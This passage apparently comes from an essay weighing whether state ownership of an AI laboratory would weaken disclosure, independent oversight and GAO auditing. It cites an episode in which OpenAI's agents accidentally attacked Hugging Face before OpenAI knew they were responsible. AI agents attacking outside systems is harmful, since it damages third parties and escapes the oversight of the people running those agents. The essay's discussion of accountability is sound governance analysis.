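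State ownership could also delay public disclosure of a failure. Hugging Face was free to announce the attack, and did so on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day. If the agents had belonged to a secret government project, officials could have asked Hugging Face to keep quiet, and perhaps gone to court, as Britain's Ministry of Defence did over the Afghan leak. The public might then not have learned about the attack for years.

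The government would also be less independent of the developer. In October Scott Kupor, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If the government owned the laboratory, its officials would be checking their own work, as Energy Department officials did at the department's weapons plants in the 1980s.

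State ownership would probably help an auditor if the laboratory were an ordinary civilian agency, but hinder one if it were an intelligence programme. Congress would have to settle GAO's access in the law that created the project, because once the project was secret, few legislators would know enough about it to notice that GAO was not auditing it.
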